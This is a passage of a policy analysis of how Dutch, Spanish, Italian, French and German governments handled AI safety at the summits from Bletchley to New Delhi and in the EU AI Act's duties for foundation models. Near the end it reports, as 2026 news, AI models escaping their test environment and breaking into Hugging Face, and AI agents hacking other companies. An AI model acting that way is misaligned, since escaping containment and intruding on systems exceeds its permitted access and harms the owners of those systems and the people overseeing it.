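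Critics of the Seoul summit had already complained that its extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. Allen and Adamson thought the complaint had "some merit", since many diplomatic meetings already covered AI in general. The complaint applies more strongly to Paris, where the added topics took up most of the programme. The Paris summit also did not finish the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned in Seoul.

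Supporters of the change could point to existing harm. The French foreign ministry cited estimates by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI had contributed to $12 billion of fraud in 2023, and that a deepfake scam had cost one company in Hong Kong $26 million. A wider agenda also gave more people a reason to come. Gilles Alcaraz, who heads the Indian office of France's national research centre, said in CNRS's *Why India Is Emerging as a Key Partner in Scientific Cooperation* that the Paris discussions had dealt with inequality, disinformation and the digital divide. These issues matter to many governments that have no frontier developer.

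Others welcomed the change because they doubted the dangers. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article about the New Delhi meeting, praised a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Those doubts have become hard to defend since the warnings about Claude Mythos that preceded Germany's decision to found a safety institute.

There was good reason to add fraud and inequality to the agenda, but that does not explain why governments stopped working on thresholds at the summits. France could have continued that work in the part of the programme devoted to trust.

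### France in New Delhi and since

Macron spoke in New Delhi in February 2026, just before Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister. According to Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, he said that "Europe is not blindly focused on regulation" and described it as a place for innovation and investment that was also a "safe space". He wanted to keep shaping "the rules of the game" with allies such as India. He now presented innovation and safety as two advantages of the same market, and no longer said that one should come before the other.

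Macron's remarks on safety were mainly about children. He made protecting them from AI and digital abuse a priority of France's G7 presidency, while an EU privacy regulator was investigating sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X. Such abuse is a serious harm from existing products, but addressing it is a separate task from testing whether a model can help with weapons. Kapoor wrote that the summits had grown from a meeting on the safe use of AI into an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair" where safety was just one aspect.

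Anne Le Hénanff, Chappaz's successor as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, was also in New Delhi. She visited the French pavilion and emphasised responsible governance of AI, according to Electronics Media's *A Landmark Week for France Highlighted by the India AI Impact Summit*. Bouverot was there too and discussed research cooperation with India's education minister, according to Udaya News' *Dharmendra Pradhan meets French envoy Anne Bouverot, discusses deepening bilateral cooperation* (2026).

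Chappaz had become France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI by January. A programme from the French development agency, AFD (2026), listed her as a speaker at a preparatory event in Paris with Eléonore Caroit, the minister delegate for international partnerships. The event was about using AI for the UN's development goals, especially in Africa and India.

Later in 2026 Le Hénanff and Roland Lescure, the economy minister, wrote a foreword for the meeting of G7 digital ministers, which was to prepare for the leaders' summit in Évian in June. They argued in the French Ministry of the Economy's *Présidence française du G7* (2026) that the issues went well beyond technology and would determine how well states could protect citizens, keep their economies competitive and preserve their sovereignty. It is unconfirmed whether any French minister has taken a position on frontier models since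 the summer, as Wildberger did for Germany in September.

### Italy at Bletchley

Urso represented Italy on the first day at Bletchley. According to Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)*, he was due to attend sessions on the misuse of AI models and on what policymakers could do about the risks. Misuse was closer to the summit's main subject than Le Maire's remarks to the press were. Urso met George Freeman, the British science minister, on the eve of the summit and was due to meet Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, during it.

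In his speech, reported by the Italian channel Business24, Urso called for binding rules to ensure that someone analyses the risks of complex systems in advance, considers how to reduce them and establishes who is responsible. He named President Biden's new executive order and the EU's work as examples, and welcomed Britain's decision to set up a safety institute. One of his reasons was that complex systems had already shown capabilities their developers had not expected. That is an argument against the German government's preference for regulating applications rather than models.

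Urso shared Le Maire's concern about power concentrating in a few private organisations. Le Maire wanted to include China in international cooperation, while Urso emphasised finding the right balance between innovation and safety among democracies that share the West's values of freedom.

It is less clear how far Urso would have gone in regulating models. Two days before the summit, he hosted Le Maire and Robert Habeck in Rome to discuss industrial cooperation on AI (Embassy of Italy in Paris, *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*), and in November the three countries produced their joint paper on foundation models. Urso later told the Italian Senate that Bletchley and the talks with France and Germany had been two key stages in his ministry's contribution to the AI Act, and he saw no conflict between them.

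Meloni, who arrived for the second day, was most worried about work. Without rules, she said, AI could leave more and more people unneeded in the labour market, with very serious consequences for the distribution of wealth. According to Il Globo, she also mentioned opaque decisions, discrimination and crime, and warned that large language models could be used for weapons, "low-tech biological damage" and cyberattacks. Her warning about misuse was more specific than any of Le Maire's reported remarks, although "low-tech" suggests less severe harm than the catastrophe described in the Bletchley Declaration.

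Meloni also met Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni* (2023), begins with their discussion of AI and its risks. The Italian government's account, *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives more space to the Middle East and migration, and mentions AI only as a theme of Italy's upcoming G7 presidency.

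### Italy from Seoul to New Delhi

Meloni sent a video message to the leaders' session in Seoul. The Italian government's full text, *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is one of the most sombre statements by any European leader at the summits, but it is about AI replacing people. She argued that earlier machines had taken over physical work and left people free for intellectual tasks, but that the intellect itself was now at risk. She warned that wealth could become still more concentrated, that the middle classes could disappear, and that races for an advantage in AI could cause tensions and even conflicts between countries. She called for global governance.

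Meloni said that "innovation, regulation and safety must go hand in hand," a position that rules out putting innovation first. She credited Bletchley with defining "agreed safety tests" for companies, but the safety testing statement had set out only a plan for testing.

No Italian minister is confirmed to have attended the ministers' session the following day. The British list of participants includes Italy, but it covers the whole summit, and Italy may be on it because of Meloni's message. The Japanese ministry did not include Italy among the session's main participants. Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* did not name Italy either, but it named only some of the countries. Italy still joined the resulting Seoul Ministerial Statement.

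By the Paris summit, where Urso spoke on a panel about AI in industry, his position had moved closer to France's. Prima Pagina News' *Parigi* (2025) reported that he backed Macron's "third way" for Europe, an alternative to the American and Chinese models. He said that AI should be safe and serve people, but that rules were not enough and Europe also needed ways to encourage investment. He promoted Italy's supercomputers as a way to keep data and expertise under European control. The report of his speech does not mention the unexpected capabilities he had described at Bletchley.

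Urso also led Italy's delegation to New Delhi, in Meloni's place. The delegation included energy and software companies, research bodies and Paolo Benanti, an expert on AI ethics. At the ministers' plenary session, Urso called for global governance mechanisms and guidelines, according to the Embassy of Italy in New Delhi's *Hon'ble Minister of Industry and Research, Adolfo Urso, participation in the AI* (2026). He said Italy was the first European country to adopt a comprehensive national law on AI, in line with the AI Act, and had applied to host one of the EU's planned "gigafactories" for computing.

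Much of the rest concerned Africa. Italy and the UN Development Programme run an AI centre in Rome that offers African start-ups more than 1.5 million hours of computing over three years. During the summit the centre signed a non-binding letter of intent with Indian and Kenyan partners to develop AI infrastructure in Africa, including voice systems in African languages. The embassy's summary of Urso's speech mentions safe and transparent use of AI, but not weapons, loss of control or frontier model testing.

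## Dutch and Spanish representatives and the dispute over rules for models

Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digital affairs, said after the first day of talks at Bletchley Park that "we need to regulate as fast as we can". Later that month, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, regulate themselves. Carme Artigas, Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, had to negotiate a compromise because Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union until the end of 2023.

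### Van Huffelen at Bletchley

Van Huffelen described the closed-door roundtables to reporters afterwards. By her account in Computer Weekly, the companies admitted that they did not know exactly what their products were doing, or whether their precautions were good enough. They also presented their safety policies, which she compared to "school kids marking their own homework". She said that many of the researchers, campaigners and officials in the room told the companies this was not enough.

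She also noticed that the companies wanted more time to test and study their models before any regulation took effect, yet wanted to put the models on the market, arguing that only ordinary users could test them properly. "This doesn't give me a lot of comfort," she said.

Van Huffelen wanted "far more" voluntary promises soon because legislation would take time, but she did not want them "to be the endgame".

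In her reported remarks, she did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. She came closest when, paraphrasing the companies, she said they knew their products could be "very harmful". Her main complaint about the summit was that it included too few people. She wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits because AI would change workplaces and health care. She also wanted more people from the Global South to take part, and cited research suggesting that generative AI would probably widen the divides between countries.

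Others at Bletchley agreed with her. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, called inclusivity the most important point from the roundtable she had chaired. Tino Cuéllar, who chaired another on international action, said AI must not become "a province in the Global North".

A wider guest list would have helped with some of these problems. Workers know how an AI system affects their jobs, and a dangerous model can harm a country with no AI developers as much as a country with several. But a union representative could not have told Van Huffelen whether the companies had assessed their own models correctly.

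### The June answer on a pause

Van Huffelen had already given parliament her view of the more dramatic warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament, asked what the government thought of the letter, and Van Huffelen replied on 27 June (Leijten and Van Huffelen, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)*).

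She recognised the concerns and was glad that technology figures had raised them. But she objected that the letter was mostly about future developments, while generative AI was already affecting education and spreading disinformation. She argued that a pause would not solve those problems, so the government had to act on them now.

A pause would not remove products already in use, as Van Huffelen said, but the letter was about training more powerful models. The harm she pointed to from existing models does not show that more powerful ones would be safe. A government could work on disinformation and slow the development of new models at the same time. Van Huffelen did not say whether she thought the letter's warnings about future systems were justified.

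Elsewhere in the answer, she cited the Scientific Council for Government Policy, a Dutch advisory body, which had found that nobody can predict how new AI will affect public values. She concluded that the government should keep learning and keep a public debate going. She also described the AI Act as a product law that places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. German officials used much the same description a few months later to argue for light obligations on models.

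Her priorities changed little between June and November, and on both occasions she talked mostly about effects on society. Her confidence in the companies did change. When a reporter asked whether the roundtables had changed her mind, she answered with the remark about regulating as fast as possible.

### Artigas at Bletchley

The best evidence that Artigas represented Spain at Bletchley is the Irish government's answer to parliament, which named her as the Spanish representative Dara Calleary had spoken to. A report by the news agency EFE, published on the Spanish-language news site ALnavío, lists Spain among the signatories but does not name a Spanish delegate. What Artigas said at the summit is unconfirmed.

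The Spanish government argued at the time that countries should regulate AI together. Two weeks after Bletchley, participants at an assembly on cooperation between Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean stressed that AI rules should be consistent and coordinated worldwide, according to *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. La Moncloa mentioned the Bletchley summit there only as one of several recent initiatives, along with a new UN advisory body on AI that Artigas was to co-chair.

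In September 2024, after leaving office, she shared Van Huffelen's concern about the Global South, arguing that AI's benefits had to reach the whole world (Newsbook, 2024). She also worried about Europe falling behind, because only 15 per cent of European companies used AI, compared with 55 per cent of American and 77 per cent of Chinese industry.

### The case for self-regulation

The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add binding duties for developers of foundation models. The Parliament and the Council had to agree on a single text, and Artigas led the talks for the Council.

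France, Germany and Italy published their joint paper in November, during these talks. It proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of detailed legal duties. Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first.

The presidency negotiates for all the member states, so Artigas also had to represent the three governments that had written the paper. How she negotiated is therefore poor evidence of what Spain itself wanted.

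The three governments had two main arguments. The first was that risks arise when somebody uses a model for a particular purpose, as Anna Christmann told the Bundestag's digital committee that month. The second was that the cost of complying with a law is a heavier burden for a small European developer, such as Mistral AI or Aleph Alpha, than for Google. Volker Wissing's warning about a race to regulate and Bruno Le Maire's wish to put innovation first both fit this economic argument. A code is also easier to revise than a law, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

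Van Huffelen's remark about homework sums up the case against self-regulation well. Under self-regulation, a developer with a product to sell decides what to test and whether the result is acceptable. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a release for further tests may lose customers to one that does not. Italy joined the paper even though Adolfo Urso had warned at Bletchley about unexpected capabilities. His warning also counted against the paper, since a company that merely uses a model has little chance of finding a danger that its developer missed.

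There was also a practical objection, unrelated to catastrophes. A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model must show that the tool is fair and reliable, and it cannot do so without information from the model's developer. Light rules for developers can therefore mean more work for the many European companies that build on their models, so the paper's economic argument could also support stricter rules.

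There is no confirmed Dutch reply to the paper. Van Huffelen did not want voluntary commitments to be the endgame, which suggests that she would have opposed the paper's proposal as a permanent arrangement, though she might have accepted it for a year or two.

### The December compromise

Negotiators reached a provisional political agreement on 8 December 2023. Six weeks later Van Huffelen and two ministers explained it to the Dutch parliament in the Dutch government's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024). The agreement has four main parts:

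- Developers of all general-purpose AI models must be transparent, so that companies building on a model get the technical documentation they need to comply with the Act themselves.
- Developers of the most powerful models, those with systemic risks, must also evaluate them and monitor serious incidents.
- Codes of practice set out how to meet these extra duties. The Commission draws them up with industry, researchers, civil society and others.
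- A new AI Office within the Commission enforces the rules.

France, Germany and Italy lost on the main question, which was whether the law should bind developers at all. They did get codes, and most models are exempt from the heavier duties. But a code under the Act explains how to meet a legal duty and does not replace it, and the Commission has the final say on whether a company has complied.

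The Dutch letter reported the result without complaint. It said the Netherlands wanted to be a front-runner in Europe in applying and regulating safe generative AI. The dangers it listed mostly concerned discrimination, disinformation, jobs and the power of a few technology companies, but it also mentioned systemic risks such as the disruption of vital processes.

The code for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. In its *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Economische Zaken* (2025), the Dutch government took this as a sign that EU rules could set standards elsewhere. Mistral's signature is the most interesting because the company was one of the few European developers that the joint paper would have spared. Signing does not prove that the rules are cheap to follow, because a company that refuses still has to meet the legal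 duties some other way.

### The Dutch in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The same letter to parliament, dated 12 December 2025, is the best official source on Dutch attendance. According to the letter, members of the government had taken part in the Bletchley and Paris summits and were still considering whether to attend New Delhi. It does not mention Seoul. The Netherlands joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so it may have sent an official, but its representative is unconfirmed.

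The week before the Paris summit in February 2025, the Dutch technology magazine Computable (2025) reported that Dirk Beljaarts, the economy minister, and Zsolt Szabó, the state secretary for digitalisation, were due to attend. They planned to go to sessions and meet colleagues and entrepreneurs, and Beljaarts would then open a Franco-Dutch economic year with his French counterpart. In its announcement, the Dutch government presented the AI Act as an opportunity for developers and businesses that also protected consumers. It is unconfirmed whether either man spoke about severe risks at the summit.

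By the end of 2025 the Dutch government sounded different from Van Huffelen. In the December letter it supported efforts to present Europe abroad as a place that invests in trustworthy AI, with less emphasis on restrictive regulation. It also wanted simpler EU laws, provided that they still achieved their purpose. But it took the security risks seriously, citing the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator, who thought AI would probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the country. It also noted that a Dutch researcher, Haroon Sheikh, had a prominent role in the expert panel set up after Bletchley.

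Prime Minister Dick Schoof led the Dutch delegation to New Delhi in February 2026, according to PMIndia (2026), the Indian prime minister's website. The purpose was largely commercial. The Dutch government's *Prime Minister Dick Schoof Visits AI Impact Summit in India* lists trade, investment, innovation, knowledge and talent as aims, along with cooperation with countries that want a safe and responsible digital future. Schoof then went to Bengaluru to visit a Philips campus and meet start-ups.

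No other Dutch minister is confirmed to have attended. The programme in the OECD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) listed Harry Verweij, the Dutch special envoy for AI, as a speaker at an event on AI and food. The event drew on a summit working group on economic growth and social good that the Netherlands and Indonesia chaired together.

Schoof said at a press conference that "innovation should not be rushed without safeguards" (Asianet Newsable, 2026). He called democratic regulation essential and did not want governments to delay it indefinitely. This is almost the reverse of Le Maire's position in 2023. But the dangers Schoof described were misinformation, fake news and unreliable results, which are milder than anything in the text the Netherlands had joined in Seoul.

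Schoof also took part in a session on how "middle powers" could shape AI, and said that their governments should cooperate to close the gap between the Global North and South, according to Elets eGov (2026). Van Huffelen had worried about the same gap at Bletchley, but her answer had been to give more people a say.

### Spain at the later summits

Spain joined the ministers' text in Seoul and the Paris Statement, but its representatives at the two summits are unconfirmed. Artigas had left the government by then. Santander's *Carme Artigas* gives her term as 2020 to 2023.

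Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez went to New Delhi with his minister for digital transformation. NewKerala's *Netherlands PM Schoof Lands in Delhi for Global AI Summit* (2026) lists Spain among the countries whose leaders came. The minister's name and any remarks either of them made there about risk or governance are unconfirmed.

On another occasion, after meeting Artigas to discuss her work at the UN, Sánchez wrote on X that AI brought great challenges "but also enormous opportunities", as El Cronista reported. He called for a worldwide dialogue to make systems safe and reliable, and for governance that defends fundamental rights. These remarks were so general that almost any government at the summits could have made them, and they did not address frontier models.

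### The duties on models in late 2026

The duties agreed in 2023 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model withdrawn, as Gao Ya (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

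Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that developers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Binding law in all 27 member states therefore covers loss of control, which the New Delhi Declaration does not mention.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for some high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. The Commission can already fine developers of frontier models, while the rules for many high-risk applications do not yet apply, which is the reverse of what Germany wanted in 2023. Some critics think the delay is too little. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes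 were "more cosmetic than real".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

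The requests followed several security incidents at AI companies. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Gao wrote that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. The incident is a better argument for binding duties than any the negotiators had in 2023, because the models did something dangerous before any customer had chosen a use for them.

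By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such cases.

### The Dutch and Spanish call for mandatory testing

In July 2026 three Dutch ministers sent parliament an international strategy for a "safe, fair and responsible AI transition" (Dutch government, 2026). In September Rob Jetten, Schoof's successor, wanted European countries to move faster on international rules and backed creating a Dutch AI safety institute, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026).

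On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the Commission. The Dutch and Spanish prime ministers signed it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the statement describes AI systems that have escaped safety tests and gained access to real systems without permission. The signatories call for mandatory testing before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds.

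This goes well beyond anything Dutch or Spanish representatives are known to have said at the four summits. The demand for testing resembles the evaluations the AI Act already requires, but the Act covers only models offered in the EU. The thresholds are similar to those that ministers planned in Seoul but never finished.

The statement also split the three governments behind the 2023 paper. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed it for Germany, but France did not sign. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign either, so most of the companies that would have to submit to the tests are based in countries that have not called for them.
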